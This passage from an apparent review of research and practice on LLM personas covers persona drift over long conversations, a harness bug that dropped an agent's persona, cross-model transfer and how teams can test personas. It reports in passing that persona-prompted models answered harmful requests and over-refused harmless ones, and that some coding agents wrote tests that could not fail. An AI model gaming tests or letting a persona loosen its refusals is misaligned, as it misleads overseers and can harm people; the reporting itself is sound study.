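*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tracked self-description and manner over time. Its personas were based on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which clinicians measure with matching questionnaires for the person and an observer, each scored from 0 to 36. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, played someone with high, moderate or low ADHD traits, or had no persona. Three models acted as observers without seeing the persona prompts. On a sample of 20 texts, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

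In 3,473 separate conversations, each model described a typical workday. The high-ADHD persona averaged 29.0 (SD 2.59) on self-report and 20.0 (SD 2.71) with observers. Persona, model and prompt accounted for all but about 7% of the variation in scores, so starting the same persona again produced much the same character.

Another 1,370 conversations ran for 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple follow-up questions. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

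| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | 28.2 (2.94) | 28.4 (2.95) | 17.5 (2.49) | 14.0 (3.87) |
| Moderate ADHD | 16.8 (4.48) | 16.8 (4.65) | 13.2 (3.94) | 10.8 (4.32) |
| Low ADHD | 0.8 (1.19) | 0.9 (1.36) | 0.1 (0.20) | 0.3 (0.49) |
| None | 14.9 (3.92) | 15.3 (4.48) | 1.4 (1.21) | 1.8 (2.09) |

The high-ADHD persona's self-reports showed no change, but observers' ratings of its ADHD traits fell by a fifth by turn 18. The standard deviation also rose, which means that the conversations had become less alike. The fall in ratings ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT-5.1. Another reason to distrust the self-reports is that models with no persona had moderate self-report scores for ADHD traits but showed almost none (bottom row).

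Some of the decline may come from how it was measured. The conversation could have moved to subjects where ADHD is less visible. The observers also rated everything written so far, and may have judged long texts differently from short ones. Their agreement with one another fell from 0.83 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

### A hundred rounds, measured cheaply

Testing a persona in longer conversations is expensive if every test question needs its own long conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided most of the cost with a method they call dialogue conditioning:

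1. A model with a persona in its system prompt has one conversation of just over 100 rounds, in which the user's messages are fixed in advance.
2. The researchers cut the conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the full one.
3. They put each of these histories in front of every question in a test set and score the answers. No answer joins the history, so every question follows exactly the same conversation.

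The score after k rounds is then

M(k) = average over questions x of score(answer to x, given the persona and the first k rounds)

A 450-question safety test with a separate 102-round conversation for each question would take 45,900 replies. Dialogue conditioning takes 102 replies for a shared conversation and 4,500 for the test. But one odd exchange in that conversation can affect every answer, so the researchers generated each conversation twice, with the user's messages in a different order.

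The study tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with eight fictional characters such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. It also tested every model without a persona. In half the conversations the user interviewed the character, and in the other half the user asked for ordinary things such as recipes and travel plans.

The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style, and referred to themselves more often as language models. These problems were worse when the user sent ordinary requests. The models' answers to a personality interview shifted from the character's towards those of the same model without a persona. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished persona answers from ordinary ones had fallen by 41% (95% interval 37% to 46%). The persona was in the system prompt throughout, and even the longest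 conversations filled less than three quarters of the model's context. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing history dilutes the persona description, which lets the model return to its default character, the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis.

At first, models with a persona followed general instructions less well than models without one, but in interviews they caught up as the persona faded. When the user sent ordinary requests, quality rose and then fell, with or without a persona. These results are uncertain because the judge model and a human rater agreed only slightly more often than chance (κ = 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement). IFBench is more reliable because a program can check whether its exact instructions were followed. Models with a persona were less accurate on it for most of the conversation, and accuracy fell steadily when the user sent ordinary requests.

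The judge and the human agreed almost perfectly on safety. Models with personas initially answered more harmful requests than the default model and also refused more harmless ones. Their refusals of harmful requests then rose towards the default level. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first explained how to kill someone painfully but refused after 102 rounds. During interviews, the models also refused more harmless questions over time. If a persona's effect on safety fades, a persona written to make an agent more cautious could lose its benefit, though this experiment did not include one.

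Larger models kept to their personas better, but persona fidelity fell significantly even in the largest. A security engineer persona is much closer to the default Assistant than a vampire persona is, so less of it can be lost, and a developer would find the loss harder to notice. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that should ask questions but might start explaining the answers instead. Even if every explanation were correct, the student would not get the intended lesson.

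### When the persona left the system prompt

A persona can also disappear because the harness stops sending it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of OpenClaw. The harness regularly sent Paul an automatic message, called a heartbeat, to have it check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user greeted Paul on Discord, and the agent referred to Paul as someone else and claimed that it couldn't send messages there.

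Fraile Navarro found that the software supplied the persona when a session started but left it out when the session resumed. Claude Code resends a system prompt with each request, but in the resumed session that prompt no longer included the added persona. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history remained complete. He had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had worn the persona away, but when he kept the persona in the system prompt on every turn, he saw no failures in 46 attempts, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word.

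This fault let him separate the effect of a persona the model can read about in the history from that of one assigned by the system prompt. He ran new sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. A session failed if the agent leaked the heartbeat's reply code, did not recognise the Discord channel or treated Paul as someone else. None of the 20 sessions with the persona present on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 with it present only on the first turn did, including all 10 that had a single heartbeat. When a conversation with a person about Paul's identity replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else, even though their system prompt lacked the persona.

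The change could also be invisible in ordinary conversation. When the user contradicted the agent, as in the original incident, ordinary conversation resumed in 13 of 37 affected sessions. In a test of agents that had recovered in this way, Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose prompt had kept the persona. He refined the scoring for this comparison after raters disagreed, but his original scoring gave a similar result (0 of 18 and 15 of 17). When the greeting did not mention Paul by name, all ten agents tested seemed normal but called themselves Claude when asked.

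One natural failure shows that this can happen, but not how often. The experiments give strong evidence that the missing prompt text was the cause, since the failure never occurred with the text present, almost always occurred without it, and was prevented in 10 of 10 sessions when the text was restored. However, they cover only one model and one family of harness, and the missing text contained heartbeat instructions and Discord channel information as well as the persona. Removing the explicit channel hint from the restored prompt made no difference, but no test separated the persona from the heartbeat instructions. The contrast between people and heartbeats is also uncertain, because the human conversation discussed Paul's identity at length and the heartbeats barely mentioned it.

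Three months later, OpenClaw users independently reported the same software fault that affected Paul, and OpenClaw's developers changed the default to send the persona on every turn. Users of other harnesses have reported similar losses. A developer can check for the problem by logging the system prompt on the second turn of a resumed session.

### Rewording the persona

Paraphrasing a persona should leave performance unchanged, as should adding the kind of irrelevant details that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested in *Principled Personas*. *Stable Personas* tested paraphrasing with three versions of each prompt: one in prose, one that rated the same characteristics on a seven-point scale, and one that reworded and reordered the prose. The choice of version accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores across separate conversations.

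That figure makes the personas look more robust than they were. For moderate ADHD, rewording the prose prompt changed the average self-report only slightly, from 21.1 to 19.3, but replacing the prose with ratings lowered it to 15.1. That six-point drop was larger than the usual spread between runs, as the standard deviation within any one version was at most 3.55. For high ADHD, the ratings gave a higher score than the prose (30.1 against 28.2). The analysis assigned each version one effect across all personas, so these opposite changes partly cancelled out. The high and low personas were also about 28 points apart, which made every other source of variation look small.

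In two smaller checks, rewording the prompt changed the size of an effect more than its direction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice written under a language-background persona with advice generated in that language. Of 17 linguistic measures, 14 kept the same direction under three wordings, and the other three had shown no significant difference originally. The size of the differences depended on the wording. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reworded the role, the layout of personal details and the instructions for simulated participants in psychology experiments. Scores varied by up to 13.3 percentage points across three wordings, always less than they varied between agent designs.

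Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, asked whether measurements from one wording help to predict a persona's effect under another. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, they defined the effect as

d = log(P(A) / P(B)) with one trait value − log(P(A) / P(B)) with another

where the two values might be a high and a low tolerance for risk. They measured 57 attributes in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After rewording, new measurements predicted the answers to unseen questions significantly better than the old ones did, in all six models tested. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old measurements often remained useful.

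Zhou and colleagues described each pattern of effects with a set of multipliers. The multipliers before and after rewording correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that similarity came from their shared average. With the average removed, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. The measurements made before rewording therefore indicated how strongly the model responded to personas in general, but were a much poorer guide to which personas had the most effect.

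A trait's effect also depended on the surrounding text. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a single trait into a full character profile, it had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. They tested models without post-training, so chat models may differ, and they used only forced-choice questions. Still, a developer who tests an attitude line by itself should test it again in the finished file.

### Moving the persona to another model

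*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same persona on three open-weight models. The persona described a workplace assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and came with three short memories of resisting pressure. In each of 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields, the models had to choose between options, then defend or change their choice after a challenge. Five repeats of each scenario under four conditions gave 5,760 runs across the three models. Kang and colleagues also repeated the whole test on each unchanged model to measure how much the results varied without a change of model.

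| Model | Followed the rules without persona and memories | Followed the rules with them | Difference in points (95% interval) | Difference between two identical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) | 0.5 |

Kang and colleagues focus on differences between models given the same persona. Replacing Gemma with GLM lowered compliance by 3.3 points and replacing it with DeepSeek lowered it by 2.5, both more than the variation between identical tests. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no significant difference. These comparisons mix the persona's effect with how each model behaves without it, so the gain from adding the persona is a better measure of that effect. Adding the persona and memories moved Gemma from the least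 compliant of the three models to the most compliant, and had no detectable effect on GLM or DeepSeek.

The differences are small, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the persona from that of the memories or compare them with neutral text of the same length. Model families differed much more when agents drafted a constitution, and in that task two models never took on the authoritarian persona.

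Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Its stated commitment to policy scored at least 4 out of 5 in every run, even without the persona. A team that used this question to check new models would have approved all three models tested, though they broke the rules in 3% to 6% of the scenarios.

These models came from different companies, whereas an automatic update usually moves an agent to a newer model from the same company. Zhou and colleagues provide partial evidence on such updates by comparing successive training stages of three open models. Between the last two stages compared, predicting the change by multiplying every persona effect by the same number left 22% to 31% of the error from assuming no change. Between the pretrained model and the first of those stages, it left 63% to 97%. Later training may therefore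 strengthen or weaken most personas by a similar proportion, which would be fairly easy to correct. However, a new commercial release can involve much more than one training stage, and none of these studies tested a working persona across successive releases.

The default Assistant has not become reliably steadier with newer releases. Ding and colleagues found no clear drift in Claude Opus 4.1 during their main coding session, but in an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points on a 0-to-3 scale. GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. The comparison between the two Opus models is loose because the figure for Opus 4.1 comes from one session. The size of the drift also depends on the judge. Across 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drift of 0.165 in Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges disagreed about the direction of that drift but agreed on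 which models drifted more.

### Reminders, summaries and fresh starts

Ding and colleagues placed a reminder of about 78 tokens just before the next question. In it, they told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and gave an example of the required output format. Scores for Assistant-like answers returned almost to the maximum on nearly every model. However, one question was about the model's favourite programming language, so the reminder practically supplied the answer. On four other formats, the reminder raised compliance by 8.1 points, no more than a similar exchange that didn't mention identity. Restating the desired behaviour may help whether or not it involves describing a character.

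Kang and colleagues tried a different reminder, which told the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not. None of the changes in compliance (+1.5, −1.4 and −0.6 points on the three models) was significant. The models already followed the rules at least 93% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

Summarising the conversation did not restore the default Assistant. Across 169 occasions when a coding agent's harness condensed its history, drift changed by an average of only −0.03 points. A fresh context should work better for an assigned persona. None of these studies tested a restart as a remedy, but the characters in *Persistent Personas?* were most faithful when the conversation history was empty, as it would be after a restart. However, a restart would lose the task information in the old conversation, which helped Ding and colleagues' agents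 write accurate tool calls.

This evidence mainly covers three of the five tests of a stable method, namely persistence over many turns, robustness to irrelevant wording and transfer between models. Kang and colleagues' scenarios are also relevant to whether limits hold under pressure, although the prompt contained the rules with or without the persona. None of these experiments tests whether a persona improves an agent's work compared with a fair control.

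## Reports from practice: how developers use personas and what they observe

Developers who use personas every day have rarely compared them with a fair control either. Their reports are more useful for showing how people build persona-based agents and which parts they later dropped. Developers are more likely to blog about successes than failures, and several of the writers work for companies that sell agents.

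### Hostile reviewers in daily use

In April 2026, an engineer at the software company Atlassian described using AI agents to build Fireworks, a system that runs programs inside small isolated virtual machines. The work took four weeks and involved no handwritten code. For each change, the engineer types "!review-pr", which starts a subagent with an adversarial persona to review the main agent's work. Agents also write tests of the whole system, run them on a real cluster and fix faults until the tests pass. Automated checks run on every pull request, and new versions reach production gradually.

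The engineer calls the tests the primary proof that the system works. The post does not give the reviewer's prompt or the number of faults it found, so Fireworks' success is no evidence that hostility helps. Atlassian sells Rovo Dev, the agent the engineer used. In a separate post, another Atlassian developer reports that replacing one large agent with specialised subagents made Rovo Dev feel "dramatically more reliable". The single agent had become forgetful as its context grew, so smaller contexts, rather than the specialist roles, may explain the improvement.

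Anyone can install the template for skills.sh's *Adversarial Code Reviewer*, which has three personas: a Saboteur who looks for ways to break the software in production, a New Hire who judges whether the code is easy to maintain, and a Security Auditor. Each must report at least one issue, so none can reply with just "LGTM" (looks good to me). Issues that two or more personas report move up one severity level, and the final verdict is BLOCK, CONCERNS or CLEAN.

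The template's description includes no test results, and two of its rules look risky. The first requires each of the three personas to find a separate fault. In the earlier invented example, where 80 of every 100 code changes were sound, this would produce 240 false alarms on the sound changes. Under the second, the severity rule, agreement counts as confirmation, although repeated verdicts from one model tend to agree whether they are right or wrong. The most useful part may be the division into production failures, maintainability and security, which a developer could keep as three checklists without the characters.

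Croftspan (2026), who develops agent tools, offers some support for dividing code review between agents. With a plain prompt, a reviewer that checked code against its plan reported 10 issues, one that checked only code quality reported 14, and one that did both reported 11. With "war stories" added to the prompts, the counts were 10, 12 and 11. Croftspan concludes that two focused reviewers beat a combined one, but two reviewers also make two passes over the code. The differences are also tiny, and a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a better review.

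### Keeping identity apart from rules

OpenClaw's separation of SOUL.md from AGENTS.md resembles Anthropic's former advice to put the role in the system prompt and everything else in the user's message. In one Anthropic sample, the system prompt introduces "AcmeBot", a company's assistant, describes its duties and sets a professional tone. The rules for dealing with users are in the user's message.

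This arrangement lets a team change or delete the persona without touching the rules, which makes it easy to set up a fair comparison. However, one of AcmeBot's rules forbids it to disclose confidential information. Putting that rule in the user's message is questionable because models give the system prompt priority.

NeuronFeed, a news site, reports an experiment in which agents with different configuration files posted on a social platform. Personality descriptions affected the agents' behaviour, especially the length of their posts, more than operating rules or the choice of model did. Posting is the sort of task a persona should influence most, so a developer can infer little from the result about whether an agent will fix a bug.

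A developer who writes as Acidbath tested personality texts for agents in 154 runs across five model families. A text of 861 characters did better than one of 2,318, and traits such as focus and thoroughness worked against each other. Acidbath had expected a personality system in long use to do best, so the result did not simply confirm the tester's expectations. Only 122 runs were usable, about 24 per model family, and these were divided among several personality texts. The short text may also have done better because of its content rather than its length, but the result is consistent with Kassis's finding that long profiles raise costs without improving answers.

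### "Code like Kent Beck"

The best case for personas comes from Kent Beck, a programmer known for test-driven development (TDD), which means writing a test before the code that must pass it. In *Taming the Genie*, Beck describes trying someone's suggestion to end programming prompts with "like Kent Beck would". He tried it on a rope, a data structure that stores a long text as linked pieces so that deleting a character doesn't require moving everything after it.

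The persona improved variable names and led to small, separate tests instead of one long test script. It did not produce Beck's preferred design, the Composite pattern, in which a piece of text and a combination of pieces are separate small classes that other code can use in the same way. Beck then asked for that pattern explicitly and compared four prompts.

| | No design instructions | Design instructions |
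|---|---|---|
| **No persona** | Ordinary style and design | Small classes in the Composite pattern |
| **"Code like Kent Beck"** | Better names and separate tests, but an ordinary binary tree | Better names, separate tests and the Composite pattern |

Beck tested every combination of persona and instructions, which is a better design than most practitioners use because it shows what each contributes. But he doesn't report scores or the number of runs, and he apparently judged the code himself, knowing what he hoped to find. It would also have been useful to test a fifth prompt that asked for clear names and small tests without mentioning him.

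Better testing style does not guarantee better tests. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, some agents wrote their tests first but produced the "expected" answer by running the same code they were testing, so the tests could not fail.

Even if plain instructions worked as well, Beck's name would be useful shorthand for many preferences that would take pages to write down. A reader of his essay objected that the model's idea of Beck also comes from people who misquoted or disagreed with him. The reader instead had a model extract the relevant advice from Beck's writing into a file, then checked the file before using it. The developer abdul-abdi takes a middle course, using primers of 50 to 80 words in the style of various thinkers. One, modelled on the writer Nassim Taleb, directs an agent's attention to rare but extreme risks. abdul-abdi warns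 that calling the resulting agents "the personas" claims too much.

The main weakness of using a name as an abbreviation is that its meaning depends on the model. A new version of the model may associate "Kent Beck" with different habits, whereas "write small, separate tests" remains clear to any model and to any colleague who maintains the prompt.

The novelist Erika Flowers makes a stronger claim, that staying in character "changed what the agent noticed". She gave the same persona file to three AI platforms and asked each for a security audit. Claude found more issues, and Flowers believes this was because it stayed in character. Her comparison varied the platform but not the persona, so it cannot show what the persona did. Running each platform again without the file would have tested that directly. She also writes that she was already committed to giving her agents rich personas.

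### Job titles as an interface for people

Even sceptics accept that names and job titles can help users of agents. *Companies Selling You AI Product Managers* describes Grok Bot, which launched in August 2026 and offers "colleagues" for jobs such as outbound sales and expense reconciliation. This framing helps because most people know how to hand a task to a colleague, but few know how to configure an automated workflow. Users can also attach schedules, approvals and stored memories to a named agent.

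According to the same article, the job titles have no effect on the quality of the work. The article examines logs from a related product, Grok Build, which splits a research task among eight subagents: a planner, four numbered researchers, two verifiers and a report writer. None has a personal name or a human profession. The article attributes the results to giving each subagent a clean context for one part of the job. For example, a single agent that reads all the material for a comparison of ten competitors' marketing at once may write ten shallow, repetitive sections, whatever its job title.

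The logs show how one company built one product, but they don't include a comparison with named experts. "Evidence verifier" is also a role, though a plain one. The author concedes that a title such as "senior sales analyst" might slightly change a model's perspective, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that titles have no effect on quality.

Giving agents separate job titles can also make a system harder to use. According to Huxiu's *猛蹬了几万行代码之后，我发现多角色Agent 和超长任务可能是两大坑* (2026), an essay on the pitfalls of multi-role agents, the company Sierra first gave its staff separate agents for customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales. Employees had to work out which one to ask, and tasks that crossed departments lost their context. Sierra then merged them into a single agent that staff reach through one Slack account. The account is second-hand and gives no measurements, but it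 suggests that familiar job titles help only when users' tasks fit them.

Different job titles may also make agents seem isolated from each other when they are not. Grok Bot's agents all share one cloud computer, including its files and login credentials, so the sales agent can reach whatever the expenses agent can. The only safeguard is the requirement for human approval.

### What Cognition kept

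Cognition sells the coding agent Devin. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, dismisses "you're a senior software engineer" as a gimmick and recommends concentrating on the information each agent receives. Ten months earlier, he had advised most people not to build multi-agent systems at all. He now describes three arrangements that Cognition uses:

- **A reviewer with a clean context.** It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe. The coding agent, which knows what the user asked for, then decides which findings to act on.
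- **A "smart friend".** The main model can consult another model when a problem is difficult. This worked with two leading models, but Cognition's smaller SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when it needed help.
- **A manager.** It divides a large job among other agents and combines their results. Managers at first gave instructions that were too detailed and wrongly assumed that the other agents knew what they knew.

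In the first two arrangements, only one agent edits the code. Yan considers loose networks of agents that negotiate with one another "mostly a distraction". His preference for a single editing agent fits an experiment reported by LeadDev, in which letting Codex rewrite Claude's solutions lowered the pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%.

Yan's bug figures need more context, because he does not report false alarms or how many bugs a reviewer that shared the coding agent's context would have found. In Song's controlled test, a single review performed almost the same in a fresh session as in the original session. A fresh session may help Cognition more because its reviewer is better or its code is harder, but the company also has a commercial interest in reporting good results.

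More recent tests support Yan's emphasis on procedure and context. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build whole programs from specifications. On randomly chosen tasks, adding subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, a single agent could achieve most of that gain when given one additional sentence, with no persona, telling it to try out a working reference program first. The gain from subagents shrank with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked more of its own work unprompted.

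Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on two models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant.

### How Anthropic's advice changed

Anthropic's advice on roles has become much more modest. In 2024, its *Give Claude a role* recommended describing the role in detail, saying that more information helps Claude "understand and embody" it. In documentation still available in November 2025, Anthropic called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts" and promised much better accuracy in complex work such as legal analysis.

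That same month, Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) said that heavy-handed role prompting was often unnecessary. It suggested replacing "You are a financial advisor" with a request to focus on risk tolerance and long-term growth. It added that a role could still help keep the tone consistent, give a product a particular character or frame a complex subject. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, still recommends a role and says that even one sentence makes a difference. Its example is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." But it now says that a role focuses "behavior and tone", and it doesn't promise greater accuracy.

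This change is consistent with the controlled tests, although Anthropic publishes no measurements for the old advice or the new. The advice is written for Claude, and other companies' models may respond to roles differently.

According to the guide, some instructions that corrected a weakness in an older model cause trouble when the prompt is moved to a newer one.

| In the old prompt | What Anthropic advises | Model concerned |
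|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Write "Use this tool when..." | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Encouragement to be thorough or use more tools | Reduce it | Claude 4.6 models |
| Instructions to verify the work | Remove them | Claude Opus 5 |
| An instruction to answer without deliberating | Lower the effort setting instead | Claude Fable 5.2 |

None of these changes concerns an identity sentence, but they do matter for the attitude line in the reviewer prompt, because "Assume the code is broken" is a request for thoroughness. If a developer added the line to correct a lenient model, it may make a more careful successor waste time or report faults that don't exist.

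In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced a strict rule against long comments, for instance, with an instruction to match the surrounding code. It also moved some of the removed text into skills, so that text was still available to the model. Shihipar's examples are rules and tool instructions, so the result is limited evidence about personas, but it does show that much of a carefully written prompt can become unnecessary.

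A prompt may need revision even when the model's name stays the same. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes a separate system prompt for each model in its consumer apps, along with the prompt's revision history. The prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, and Anthropic updated it three months later.

### How a team can test its own persona

A team does not need a research laboratory to find out whether its persona helps. For the reviewer prompt, it could proceed as follows:

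1. **Collect past work with known outcomes.** Forty code changes would be a reasonable start, 20 with faults that came to light later and 20 that have caused no trouble.
2. **Write down a prediction and a decision rule.** Before comparing testing methods for coding agents, the programmer Dan Luu recorded his guesses, including 55% confidence that TDD would do worse than the alternatives. A team should also decide how large a gain would justify keeping the persona.
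3. **Remove only the identity sentence.** "You are a senior security engineer" becomes "This is a security review", and the rest of the prompt stays the same. The attitude line needs its own test.
4. **Fix the conditions.** Both versions should run in the same setup, on an exact model version instead of an alias.
5. **Repeat and mix the runs.** Five runs of each version on each change make 400 in all. Alternating the versions prevents a temporary fault in the service from affecting only one of them.
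6. **Score without knowing the version.** The team should record faults caught, false alarms, format errors and tokens used. Separate figures for faulty and sound changes will show whether the persona merely makes the reviewer flag more code.

For each change, the team then subtracts the average score without the identity from the average score with it, as in the paired tests of expert personas. If the average of these differences is d and their standard deviation is s, an approximate 95% interval for n changes is

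d ± 2s / √n

Suppose the identity sentence raises the share of correct verdicts by 4 percentage points on average, with s = 20 points. For 40 changes, the interval runs from about −2 to +10, so the persona might help or do slight harm. Narrowing the margin to 4 points would take about 100 changes. Running the same 40 changes more often would reduce the random variation in each change's results but would not make the changes more representative of the team's work.

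Running the same version twice, as Kang and colleagues did, is also worthwhile. If those two runs differ by 4 points, a 4-point gap between different versions means little.

When the model changes, the team should run both versions again. If it reruns only the version with the identity, it may credit the persona with an improvement that came from the new model. If the interval still includes zero after a reasonable number of changes, the team can delete the identity sentence, or keep it if people like having a named reviewer.
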